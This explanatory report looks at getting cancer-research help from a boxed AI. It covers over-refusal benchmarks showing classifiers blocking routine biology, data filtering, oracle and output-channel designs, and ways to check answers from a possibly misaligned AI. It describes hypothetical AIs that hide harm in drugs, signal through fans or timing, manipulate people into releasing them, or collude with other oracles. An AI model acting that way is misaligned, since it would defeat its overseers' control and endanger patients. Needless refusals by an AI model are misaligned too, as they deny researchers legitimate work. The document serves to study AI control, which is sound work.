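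Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to predict how genetic changes to a common type of viral vector would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The company found the result promising for gene therapy but worrying, because the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

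Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two older examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A developer who sees only the request can't easily tell a vaccine researcher from someone who intends harm.

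### Removing biology from the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public test of data filtering. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, some on the full data and others on filtered data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards.

The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. This cut about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set and 9 per cent in a smaller, more specialised set used at the end of training. A looser version used a classifier to review the suspicious documents in the smaller set, and removed only about 5 per cent of that set.

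Filtering worked well. On one version of a test of dual-use biology, the filtered models did no better than random guessing, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. But viral vectors were one of the test's six topics, so the researchers counted ignorance of a subject that gene therapists need as part of that success. Their separate test of harmless biology used only high-school and college questions, and left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlapped with the dual-use test. The experiments therefore can't show how much filtering would hurt a model doing cancer research.

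The looser filter removed some documents unnecessarily. Of a few that O'Brien and colleagues sampled at random, one explained how to look for proteins linked to the progression of prostate cancer, and another was a study of patients with hepatitis B, a major cause of liver cancer. The filter also removed an article about a college basketball tournament, apparently because it mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers deliberately erred on the side of removing too much, and they expect better filters to make fewer mistakes.

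*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a more selective exclusion. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California and its partners, is a model trained on DNA instead of text. Its training data leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, but includes viruses that infect bacteria.

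Evo 2 became very poor at modelling the excluded viruses. Its predictions did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked in experiments. BioNews reported that it produced only random DNA when researchers prompted it for the genomes of viruses that infect humans. Yet a classifier built on Evo 2 outperformed earlier methods at judging mutations in BRCA1, a gene in which harmful mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. Evo 2 is therefore still useful for assessing inherited cancer risk, but it would be almost no help to someone designing an oncolytic virus. To measure how much the exclusion reduced Evo 2's abilities overall, researchers would have to compare it with an otherwise identical model that was also trained on the missing viruses.

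With filtering, unlike the other restrictions, a developer can't simply switch the knowledge back on. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. Their filtered models could still answer questions about dual-use biology when given the relevant abstract, so a company could keep that literature in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. A boxed AI's operators could do the same with its library. But the test asked for answers that were already in the abstract. Designing a new viral vector would require the AI to combine ideas from a whole field it had never studied.

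### How often models refuse legitimate research

Refusal training and classifiers leave the knowledge in the model but prevent some people from using it. This matters most in long projects, because one refusal can stop all the steps that follow. If each step has a probability q of being refused, the chance of finishing n steps is (1 − q)ⁿ. A model would finish a 50-step project about 60 per cent of the time if the chance of refusal at each step were 1 per cent, and about 8 per cent of the time if it were 5 per cent. In practice refusals cluster by topic, so an AI might analyse tumour genomes for weeks without trouble and fail at the first step of a project on oncolytic viruses.

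*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The test used 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when they develop antivenoms. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones.

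Most refusals came from the companies' classifiers. For GPT-5.5, the classifier blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4 per cent. Wintermute and colleagues concluded that the classifiers reacted mostly to a request's vocabulary rather than its biology. If so, classifiers that examined requests more carefully could hinder researchers much less without being less safe.

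The routine tasks are legitimate, but many are dual-use, and the researchers accept that a cautious company might reasonably refuse some of them, so these figures may include justified refusals. The researchers also chose tasks from fields such as virology and microbiology, where refusals are most likely, so the rate for cancer research as a whole is probably lower. The lead authors work at biotech software companies, which would benefit from fewer refusals.

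*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) made prompts easier to compare by giving each of 47 protein-design tasks three different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. One of the human proteins was EGFR, the target of several lung cancer drugs. Across all 141 prompts, the refusal rates of 19 models ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent.

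Refusing more often did not make a model better at distinguishing the three kinds of target. The researchers measured this with Youden's J, the share of risky requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions and was no better at spotting dual-use requests, which suggests its extra refusals fell mainly on harmless work.

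Weidener and colleagues also cite a test in which three of six leading models refused every task that involved standard protein-design software. A laboratory using one of those models would have made no progress on these tasks, while a laboratory using one of the other three might not have noticed a restriction. *BioTIER* (2026), another benchmark, argues that developers need not choose between blocking whole areas of biology and allowing almost everything. These results support that view, since some models are both more helpful than others and more selective about what they refuse.

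### Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of approved users. Because the underlying AI is the same, comparing the two is close to an experiment on how much a restriction reduces a model's usefulness.

When one of Fable's classifiers detects a restricted request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. At launch this was Opus 4.8, which answered most questions about biology and chemistry. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI na świecie nie chce mówić o katarze* (2026) reports that The Verge found Fable wouldn't explain mitochondria, hay fever or how asthma drugs work, though it did answer questions about DNA and cancer. However, NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reports that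 the immunologist Derya Unutmaz posted a screenshot in which Fable appeared to refuse a request for the "top 10 unanswered questions on cancer research".

On 7 August Anthropic announced that a retrained classifier had cut these biology handovers by about 85 per cent. Patients, students and doctors gained most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a lesser model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The restrictions therefore affect work on cancer drugs, almost all of which require molecular design and all of which require toxicology.

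At the June launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards on all topics together took effect in under 5 per cent of sessions. That figure reveals little about cancer research, because most people use Fable for other things. What a user loses depends on two quantities:

average loss = share of tasks handed over × (score of the better model − score of the lesser model)

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, gives a rough idea of the second quantity. On a benchmark of scientific research, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 per cent and Opus 5 scored 29.0 per cent. With that gap, a user who has 5 per cent of their tasks handed to Opus 5 loses about one percentage point on average, while a drug designer who has 90 per cent handed over loses about 21. The real gap could be wider, because Opus 5 did any biology tasks in the benchmark that triggered Fable's safeguards.

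Anthropic has published several other results that bear on the cost, but none directly compares cancer research with and without the restrictions.

| Comparison | Result | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on a coding benchmark | 60.9% and 55.8% | The safeguards |
| Mythos 5 and Opus-class models at proposing hypotheses in molecular biology | Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos about 80% of the time | The model |
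| Mythos 5.1 and typical current methods at designing proteins that bind to a target | Nearly 50% of designs worked, compared with 10–15% | The model and the methods |

Only the coding result isolates the effect of the safeguards, and it has nothing to do with biology. The comparison of hypotheses is the closest measure of what a blocked biologist loses. The scientists didn't know which model had written which hypothesis, but they judged how good the ideas looked before most of them had been tested. Two outside organisations tested the protein designs in the laboratory. EGFR was again one of the targets, and the best Mythos design bound to it ten times as tightly as the best entry in an earlier design competition. Anthropic doesn't give Opus 5's score on the same targets, so Opus 5 might have done nearly as well.

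A proper test would give both versions the same set of cancer problems, have people run the experiments each one proposed, and count how many gave useful results. Anthropic has the models to do this. Until someone does, the evidence supports only the rough conclusion that the restrictions hinder drug designers a good deal and most other users very little.

### Whether the risk justifies the cost

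Anthropic defends the restrictions by arguing that wrongly blocking a question does far less harm than a successful biological attack could. It says its tests show that Fable could give a malicious user significant help that they couldn't get elsewhere. It also cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes. The company says that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed Fable by weeks or months.

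Even a good classifier will mostly block innocent people, because they far outnumber attackers. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 comes from someone planning a weapon. A classifier that wrongly stops 5 per cent of harmless requests would stop about 5,000 of them for every dangerous request it received. Blocking them could still be worthwhile if the attack would have killed thousands of people and the 5,000 researchers each got a slightly worse answer from Opus. It would be harder to justify if one of those researchers would otherwise have found a cancer treatment.

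In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argues against the restrictions. The biologist complains that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological risk but publishes little evidence that its models are competent at biology. If governments believed those claims and required every company to adopt Fable's original restrictions, that could hold back new therapies for decades.

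The complaint about evidence is fair, but Anthropic can't fully answer it, because a detailed public account of how a model helps with weapons would be dangerous. Outsiders have to take much of what Anthropic says about the risk on trust, though the company has reported that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the next risk tier in its own safety policy. The biologist's fear about regulation is more speculative. Fable's first set of restrictions lasted about two months before the company that imposed them loosened them.

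### What vetted access can restore

Both sides could accept giving known scientists the full model and everyone else the restricted one. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a platform for verified scientists shouldn't have to meet the same standard as a public chatbot. Anthropic developed its version, the Life Sciences Verification Program, with the US government. Participants can use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, while the model's other safeguards stay on.

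By September the programme had enrolled only its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to organisations in the United States. Anthropic planned to admit more scientists and foreign partners. How much of the cost such a programme removes depends on its reach as well as its rules:

share of the loss that remains = 1 − (share of the research done by people with access × share of their loss that access removes)

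Suppose that vetted access removes 90 per cent of the loss for the researchers who have it. If they do 5 per cent of the relevant research, about 95 per cent of the total loss remains. If they do 80 per cent, only 28 per cent remains. Vetted access could therefore remove most of the loss, but a programme with a handful of American participants does not. For example, a small laboratory in Copenhagen with a good idea for an oncolytic virus would still be using Opus.

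The developers of a boxed AI built to work on cancer could remove nearly all the refusals and classifiers, because a single project would have relatively few users and the developers could vet them all. They would still need to have trained the AI on virology and toxicology, or put the literature in its library. Vetting also addresses only the danger that people will misuse the AI. If the developers fear that the AI itself is misaligned, they have more reason to leave virology out of its training, even though the AI would then be poorly suited to designing viral vectors or oncolytic viruses.

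## Getting answers out and checking them

Developers who fear that the AI is misaligned can leave its knowledge intact and restrict what it sends out. The more they restrict its output, the less room a misaligned AI has for persuasion, bribes or hidden instructions. But the output still has to be detailed enough to describe a cure, and people then have to decide whether to trust the answer.

### Measuring the channel

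Engineers measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If an AI can give any of N answers, each carries at most log₂ N bits, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible answers.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this formula to software agents that an attacker might trick into leaking secrets. A program at the exit compares each output with an approved list and treats anything else as a rejection. With n answers on the list, the agent can send at most log₂(n + 1) bits per output, however clever it is. A cancer project could do the same with a list of drugs.

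The table below assumes 2,000 approved drugs, 200 kinds of cancer and 10⁶⁰ possible drug-sized molecules, a common rough estimate.

| Answer | Number of possible answers | Bits (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One approved drug | 2,000 | 11 |
| One approved drug for one kind of cancer | 400,000 | 19 |
| A pair of approved drugs | 2 million | 21 |
| A new molecule | 10⁶⁰ | 200 |
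| A new protein of 500 amino acids | 20⁵⁰⁰ | 2,160 |
| The genome of a new virus with 150,000 DNA letters | 4¹⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 300,000 |

With a cap of 25 bits, a boxed AI can name an existing drug, the cancer it should treat, one of eight doses and one of four schedules. It can't describe a new molecule, protein or virus. When Google and Yale's model picked silmitasertib out of about 4,000 drugs, the choice took only 12 bits to express, so it would have fit within the cap.

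Choosing a drug takes few bits because people outside the box already have the list. Chemists can make the list much longer without adding many bits. Suppliers publish catalogues of billions of molecules they could make to order, and picking one out of a billion takes only 30 bits. The AI could then propose a molecule that nobody has ever made, provided it was in the catalogue. But a short answer is only reassuring if people know that everything on the list is safe, and nobody has tested most of the catalogue.

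Limiting the length of each answer also achieves little if people keep asking questions. Two hundred yes-or-no answers can specify a molecule as well as a single 200-bit answer. They can also spell out "Release me and I will cure your daughter", which takes about 190 bits. The developers therefore have to limit the total length of all the answers, or make sure the AI can't coordinate them.

The calculation covers only the channel the developers intended. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan.

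### What one bit is worth

Even a one-bit answer could be valuable. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) imagined a scientist with two possible cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work. Each would take three years to develop and test, so the scientist asks the AI which to try first. Choosing the wrong one delays the cure by three years, so a correct answer saves a year and a half on average compared with tossing a coin. If there were eight candidates, only one of which worked, and the scientist had to test them one at a time, a correct three-bit answer would save an average of ten and a half years.

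Yampolskiy considered such a question safe because people could eventually answer it without the AI. If the AI lied, the scientist would lose up to three years, but the lie could not introduce a treatment that people had not already chosen to test. Such questions are rare, though, because scientists seldom know that one of their candidates will work, and somebody has to think of the candidates first.

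### An oracle that picks from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes two designs meant to be safe even if the AI is superintelligent and would do anything to escape. The paper assumes that the box is otherwise perfect, and that at least one message the AI could write would get people to release it.

Their low-bandwidth oracle works as follows:

1. People write a list of answers that they are confident could not lead to the AI's release.
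2. The AI picks one.
3. People act on the answer and see what happens.
4. They reward the AI according to how good the answer was.
5. The episode ends, and nothing that happens later affects the reward.

The AI would rather send a message that freed it, but no such message is on the list.

One way to set the AI's reward is to rank the possible answers afterwards. If there are n answers and the AI's choice ranks r-th, it receives (n − r) / (n − 1), which is 1 for the best answer and 0 for the worst. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is picking the share that will rise most in a week. Those answers are easy to rank because anyone can look up how all the shares did. Ranking 20 cancer drugs would mean testing all 20, which would identify the best one without the AI.

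They suggest a method that needs fewer tests in such cases. People test the AI's choice against another option picked at random from the list, and reward the AI according to how much better its choice does. For cancer drugs this requires two tests instead of 20. The tests might take weeks on cells in a dish or years in patients, and the episode can't end until the results are in. People could shorten the episode by rewarding tumour shrinkage, but then the AI would choose the drug that shrinks tumours most, even if another drug kept patients alive longer.

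The episodes have to be separate because answers that are harmless one at a time can be dangerous together. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If they can't reward either oracle until they have both halves, the two could each supply half of a message that gets them released. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking the first half, rewarding that oracle and shutting it down before asking the next.

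Some drug questions do break up like this. People could ask which class of drug to use, test a typical member of that class, and then ask which member is best. The AI could sometimes send out even a new molecule in pieces. Chemists have developed several cancer drugs, including the melanoma drug vemurafenib, by finding a small fragment that sticks weakly to the target protein and then enlarging it, testing it at each stage. A boxed AI could suggest one enlargement at a time. That would take many more rounds of experiments than sending the whole design at once, and testing whether a fragment binds doesn't show whether the finished drug is safe.

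This oracle also accounts for people reading its answer, so it may choose one that comes true because they read it. For example, a share can rise because a famous oracle picked it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) counts this effect, called performativity, among the basic problems with oracles. It is less of a problem in medicine than in finance, because predicting that a tumour will grow more slowly doesn't slow it. If doctors and patients don't know who is getting the AI's drug, their hopes also can't easily affect the trial's result.

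### An oracle that earns its reward when nobody reads the answer

The counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length. It is safe, if it works, because manipulating its readers would not earn it anything. Suppose a company wants to know whether a clinical trial will succeed:

1. The company defines success exactly and asks the AI for a probability.
2. The AI writes down its forecast.
3. A random process decides whether to hide the forecast, with a probability of, say, 1 per cent. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
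4. If there is no erasure, the AI receives no reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the forecast.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the forecast. The company runs the trial anyway, and an automatic system compares the hidden forecast with the result and rewards the AI.

The reward could be:

reward = E × [1 − (F − o)²]

Here E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is 1 if the trial succeeds and 0 if it fails, and o is the probability that the AI states. If the AI believes that the trial has a 30 per cent chance of success and there is an erasure, stating 0.3 earns it 0.79 on average, while stating 0.9 earns only 0.43. It does best by reporting what it believes. The AI would earn nothing by using its forecast to persuade readers to open the box, because it receives no reward when anyone reads the forecast.

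The AI doesn't know in advance whether an erasure will happen, so it has to take every question seriously. If the company asks about 100 trials, it will on average lose one forecast and have to run that trial, even if the forecast would have been a reason to skip it. This is a small loss if the other 99 forecasts are good, because most drugs that enter trials fail.

Because the AI is scored only on forecasts that are erased before anyone reads them, it predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors and customers saw a prediction, they reacted to it, and the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. If the network predicted 6 for a company that would have made 6, the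 company made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for erased predictions but not for those that people read. Reading the forecast should change the outcome much less for most clinical trials, although a hopeful forecast might help a trial recruit patients.

The design suits forecasts because the trial can go ahead whether or not anyone has read them. It doesn't suit new drugs, because to reward the AI for a molecule after an erasure, someone has to make and test it, which they can't do without reading the answer. Robots could make it without showing anyone the formula, but the answer would still have left the box. The AI's reward would then depend on what its molecule did in a real laboratory, which would give it a reason to influence the laboratory.

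People have looked for ways round this. Armstrong's 2019 post *Contest* offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. Several entries proposed asking it to predict what people would write. A cancer laboratory could ask for the paper it would publish in two years if it never saw the prediction. After an erasure, the laboratory would do the research unaided, and a program would measure how similar its paper was to the prediction. Otherwise, the laboratory could read the prediction at once and save up to two years.

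This would produce only what people were about to discover anyway, and the AI would have to predict the results of experiments that nobody had done. One reader also warned that if a hostile AI might take over during those two years, the oracle would predict whatever that AI would publish, and so could pass that AI's message to people today.

The formula guarantees honesty only if the AI cares about nothing but this reward, and building such an AI is another problem. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that an oracle that ignores all the effects of its predictions would be ideal for safety, but that one is unlikely to arise by default and nobody knows how to train one reliably. In a discussion of *Oracle paper*, a post about the two designs, a reader worried that an oracle might help free other oracles because it expected them to do the same for it.

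### A modelled patient in a modelled room

In *AI, cure this fake person’s fake cancer!*, Armstrong proposed getting new treatments out of an AI by giving it goals that have nothing to do with the real world. His plan goes roughly like this:

1. People build an extremely detailed computer model of a sealed room. It contains a person with advanced cancer, a month's supply of food and air, surgical tools and equipment for mixing chemicals.
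2. They define, as well as they can, what it means for the modelled person to be alive and free of cancer.
3. They give the AI the goal of bringing this about in the model, and no other goal.
4. The AI sends commands to the equipment in the room.
5. People look at what happened. At first the AI will probably kill the patient through some loophole in the definition, so they tighten the definition and run it again.
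6. Once the treatment seems to work, they try it on modelled patients with other cancers and then adapt it for real ones.

An AI that cares only about the model has no reason to set a trap for the people studying it by hiding something in the treatment, so they can examine everything it did without limiting the length of its answer. They can also restart the room as often as they like, so they don't have to get the definition right the first time.

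The proposal fails because it needs a model of the body that nobody can yet build. To show whether a new drug works, the modelled body has to respond as a real one would, so its builders must already know how tumours become resistant, how they suppress the immune system, and much else that researchers are trying to find out. Armstrong says that the method would need at least a simulation of a whole human brain, and that using a worse model is an unsolved problem. Today's models are far worse, and the tests of virtual cells showed that they can barely predict how a single cell responds to an unfamiliar genetic change.

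An AI that searches hard for a cure will also find the places where the model is wrong. Suppose it tries a million treatments, one of which would really work, and the model wrongly predicts a cure for one treatment in 10,000. The AI ends up with about 100 false cures and one real one, and it can't use the model to tell them apart. The list would still be useful, since a laboratory can test 101 treatments far more easily than a million, but those tests would have to identify the real cure.

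A reader suggested pausing the model whenever it reaches something science doesn't cover, doing a real experiment and feeding in the result. That would work, but it brings back the repeated experiments that the model was supposed to replace. Another reader pointed out that anyone with such a good model could search it with much simpler software. A third thought that an accurate simulation of a person with cancer might be conscious and suffer, which Armstrong admitted he had not considered.

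The idea works better on smaller problems that people can describe completely. Armstrong compares the simplest cases to having an AI search for proofs and a program check them, since the rules of logic fully describe everything that matters to a proof.

### Ranking answers by how well people can check them

If developers allow the AI to give long answers, safety depends more on checking them. Some kinds of answer are much harder to check than others, and the table ranks them from easiest to hardest.

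| Kind of answer | How people check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program checks every step | A statement that doesn't mean what people think it means |
| Computer code | People read it, test it and prove things about it | A fault that only a rare input triggers |
| Forecast | They compare it with what happens | One lie among many honest forecasts |
| Choice of a known drug | They run a trial and consult existing safety records | A better drug that the AI kept to itself |
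| New molecule | They test it on cells, animals and patients | Harm that is rare, delayed or conditional |
| Self-replicating therapy | They do the same tests and monitor the patient's contacts | What it turns into as it multiplies |

A formal proof comes first because people can validate it "independent of the alignment status" of the AI that produced it, as *Provably safe systems* (2023) puts it. People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the one they meant, as with Erdős's Problem 741.

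The proof doesn't even have to leave the box. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes a checker that reads the proof, destroys it and sends out a single bit to report that the theorem is true. For answers longer than one bit, people could ask for the shortest design that meets a mathematical specification, with ties broken by alphabetical order. Only one answer is then correct, so the AI can't choose among correct answers to serve a purpose of its own.

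The checker has to confirm that no shorter or earlier design exists, which may be impossible to do line by line. It can instead use an interactive proof, asking random questions that only a truthful AI could keep answering correctly. For example, an AI might tell a colour-blind person that the two balls they are holding are different colours. The person swaps the balls or leaves them alone, out of the AI's sight, then asks whether they were swapped. A bluffing AI would have to guess, and would get 20 answers in a row right about once in a million attempts.

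The AI could still send a message by refusing to answer or by choosing when to answer. Releasing every answer at a fixed time stops it from signalling through timing. Refusal is harder to deal with, because people can't easily tell whether the AI is unwilling or unable to solve the problem.

The greater limitation is that few urgent problems have a mathematical specification. *Relevant limited AI* remarks that nobody has produced a plan for saving the world that requires only knowing which theorems are provable. Nor can anyone ask for a proof that a drug cures cancer, because whether a patient recovers is not a mathematical question.

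Computer code is harder to check than a proof, but there are several ways to check it. A cancer project might want a program that reads a tumour's genes and recommends a dose. Programmers can read the code, run it on past cases, and sometimes prove that it meets a specification. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, note that engineers already use theorem provers on software whose failure would be disastrous. Testing alone is much weaker, because a hidden instruction that activates on one particular 64-bit number would escape almost any test. Trying every such number at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years.

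People may also overlook something that the AI left out. Commenting on *How to safely use an optimizer*, the writer Gwern Branwen imagined an oracle that supplies a long list of computer commands for curing cancer. Experts find nothing hostile in it and run it. But none of the commands sets a password on the database, and within hours strangers have copied the AI and removed its safeguards. The oracle had only done what people asked. The proposal's author replied that keeping the AI's machine offline and running the plan on a different one would have prevented this. That is correct, but somebody has to remember to do it.

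Forecasts are easy to score, but a five-year forecast takes five years to check. A single result also proves little, because a trial with a 90 per cent chance of success will still fail one time in ten, so people have to judge the AI on many forecasts. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends waiting until the AI has given its answers and then picking some at random to check, so that it can't behave well only when it expects a check. If the AI lies in a fraction f of its answers, the probability that k checks will catch at least one lie is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With 300 checks, people would have a 95 per cent chance of catching an AI that lies 1 per cent of the time. If it tells one lie in 10,000 answers and people check 1,000 of them, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding the lie.

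In medicine, some lies would go undetected unless the company looked for them. If the AI predicts that a good drug will fail, the company cancels the trial and nobody learns that the drug works. The only way to catch these lies is to run trials of some of the drugs the AI predicts will fail, which is expensive.

When the answer is a known drug, the worst outcomes are limited, because doctors have given it to thousands of people and know most of what it does. A misaligned AI could still waste a trial by recommending a useless drug, or recommend a fairly good one and conceal a much better one. Asking several different AIs separately would help, because a lie is less convincing unless they all tell the same one. But AIs that learned from the same data may make the same choice for the same bad reason. Pairs of drugs are riskier than single drugs, because two thousand drugs make about two million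 pairs and nobody has studied most of them.

A new molecule has no such record. It may do what the AI promised and also do something else. If many molecules would pass every test, the AI can choose among them for its own reasons. *How to safely use an optimizer* suggests limiting that choice by randomly excluding most molecules before the AI answers. Suppose a billion molecules would pass, and 1,000 of them would also do some hidden harm. If people exclude all but one molecule in 100,000, about 10,000 of the billion remain, and the chance that any of the harmful ones is among them is about 1 per cent. The AI then has to search harder to find an allowed molecule that passes.

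Chemists could apply a version of this idea by making many close relatives of the AI's molecule and picking at random among those that work. The method depends on harmful molecules being rare among those that pass, and nobody knows how rare they are. The AI might also claim to have found nothing until people relaxed the rule enough to let a harmful molecule through.

Self-replicating therapies come last because releasing one can also release variants that nobody has tested. An oncolytic virus copies itself inside the patient, its copies can mutate, and some may infect other people. The oral polio vaccine, which contains a weakened live virus, shows that this can happen without any ill intent. On rare occasions, the virus has regained the ability to spread and cause paralysis. Doctors can stop prescribing an ordinary drug if something goes wrong, but they can't recall a virus that has started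 to spread. Engineered immune cells also multiply, but they stay in the patient, so they are much closer to an ordinary drug in this respect.

### Trials that assume somebody is trying to cheat

Clinical trials catch many side effects, but researchers design them assuming that nobody is trying to hide any. They choose what to measure based on experience with similar drugs, and how long to measure it based on the disease and the budget. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once among 1,000 people who take the drug. Researchers accept the risk of missing some harms because they expect those harms to be mostly rare or mild. A designer who wanted a drug to do damage could make it cause harms that the trial would miss.

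Car makers have already beaten an official test in this way. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software did not expect a test. A trial that took deliberate harm seriously would need similar changes:

| | Looking for ordinary side effects | Looking for deliberate harm |
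|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Problems that similar drugs have caused | Those, plus others that people choose at random after the AI has finished its design |
| Participants | Patients likely to benefit, often without other illnesses | Also the kinds of people whom trials usually leave out |
| Length | Until the main result is clear | Years longer, while the number of people taking the drug grows slowly |
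| The AI's role | It can help to design the trial | It has no part in the trial and doesn't know the plan |

The last row is a problem for anyone who hopes AI will make trials faster, because the AI that invented the drug should not also decide how to test it.

Chemicals can cause harm that appears long after any normal trial would have ended. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed the hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women, and some of their daughters developed a rare cancer as teenagers or young adults. Causing such harm deliberately would be difficult, because the AI would have to know how a molecule affects people many years later. A boxed AI could learn this only from existing records or from experiments that it asks people to do, and those requests might reveal its plan. If it can't reliably predict which drugs will help patients, it probably can't reliably design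 one that harms them years later either, though this protection weakens as the AI gets better at medicine.

The extra checks could take longer than any delay the box causes. Five more years of follow-up is ten times the six months that a box added in the earlier example. A drug from an unrestricted AI would need these checks too, since people would have at least as much reason to be suspicious of it. Some patients wouldn't have to wait for them. Someone with a few months to live could reasonably take a new molecule that might do harm in ten years, because the risk is theirs alone. A patient who took a virus that can spread would also be putting other people at risk.

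## Whether a useful box can be a safe one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, argue that a box can be safe or useful but not both, and that no amount of checking would change this. They make the argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

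### The "safe but useless" argument

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with an AI whose owners bury its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never go near them. It can't hurt anyone, but it can't cure cancer either. They then suppose that the owners let the AI talk to one person, Alice, hoping to get new technology from it. To build something that no human could have invented, Alice will have to do many things that she doesn't fully understand, so the AI can effectively act in the world through her.

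The argument has three premises:

1. An AI that affects nothing outside its box is useless.
2. To get something very valuable from the AI, people have to follow instructions that they don't fully understand.
3. A channel that can carry such instructions can also carry harmful ones.

If all three are true, a box stops being safe as soon as it becomes useful.

The argument holds even if nobody could ever persuade Alice to open the box, because she could do the damage herself by following the AI's instructions. People often mistake it for a claim about persuasion, which is a separate risk. Yudkowsky, playing a boxed AI in a private chat, once persuaded someone to release him, even though that person had agreed to pay him $20 if he succeeded.

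The first premise resembles Chalmers's remark that a perfectly leakproof box would be pointless. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's account of a talk by Chalmers, lists his rules for such a box: create the AI in a simulated world, give it no "red pills" (a reference to the film *The Matrix*), let nothing in from outside, and go slowly. People should be able to watch the AI, but it shouldn't see how they react, since it could learn from their reactions how to manipulate them. A cancer project could not follow these rules, because it needs data from outside, and even the choice of which proposals to test would show the AI something about the people reading them.

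### Testing the premises

The first premise is true, but it doesn't establish how much an AI has to affect the world to be useful. Google and Yale's model needed only 12 bits to pick out silmitasertib, and Yampolskiy's scientist with two possible cures needed only one bit to choose between them. Many levels of influence are possible between a computer buried in concrete and an AI whose instructions Alice always follows.

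The second premise combines two kinds of ignorance. Alice may not understand why something works, or she may not know what it will do. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. They could do this fairly safely because they had seen what it did to a great many patients. Alice is in more danger if she doesn't know what the AI's invention will do than if she doesn't know why it works. A chemist could understand every step of a recipe and still not know how the finished molecule will affect the liver.

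Whether the third premise holds depends on the problem. The table applies when the AI is hostile, it can communicate only through its answers, and people carry out the usual checks properly.

| What people ask for | What Alice does with the answer | The worst likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof of a conjecture | Runs a program that checks it | She gets no proof |
| A choice from a vetted list of drugs | Runs a trial of the chosen drug | She wastes the trial |
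| A new molecule | Makes it and gives it to patients | It harms those patients in a way the trial missed |
| A new virus that attacks tumours | Grows it and injects it | It spreads to people who never agreed to take it |
| A method for building a safer AI | Uses it to train a more powerful AI | People lose control of that AI |

The third premise fails in the first two rows, however clever the AI is. If the AI can only choose from a list, it can do no more harm than the worst choice on the list, and people can examine the whole list before asking the question. A proof checker offers similar protection.

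The premise is much stronger for new biological designs. A channel that can carry the genome of a helpful virus can also carry the genome of a dangerous one, and the two genomes may look very similar. Only a handful of mutations keep the weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine from causing paralysis. People could sequence the AI's virus and confirm it matches the design, but they still wouldn't know what it might become after spreading for a year.

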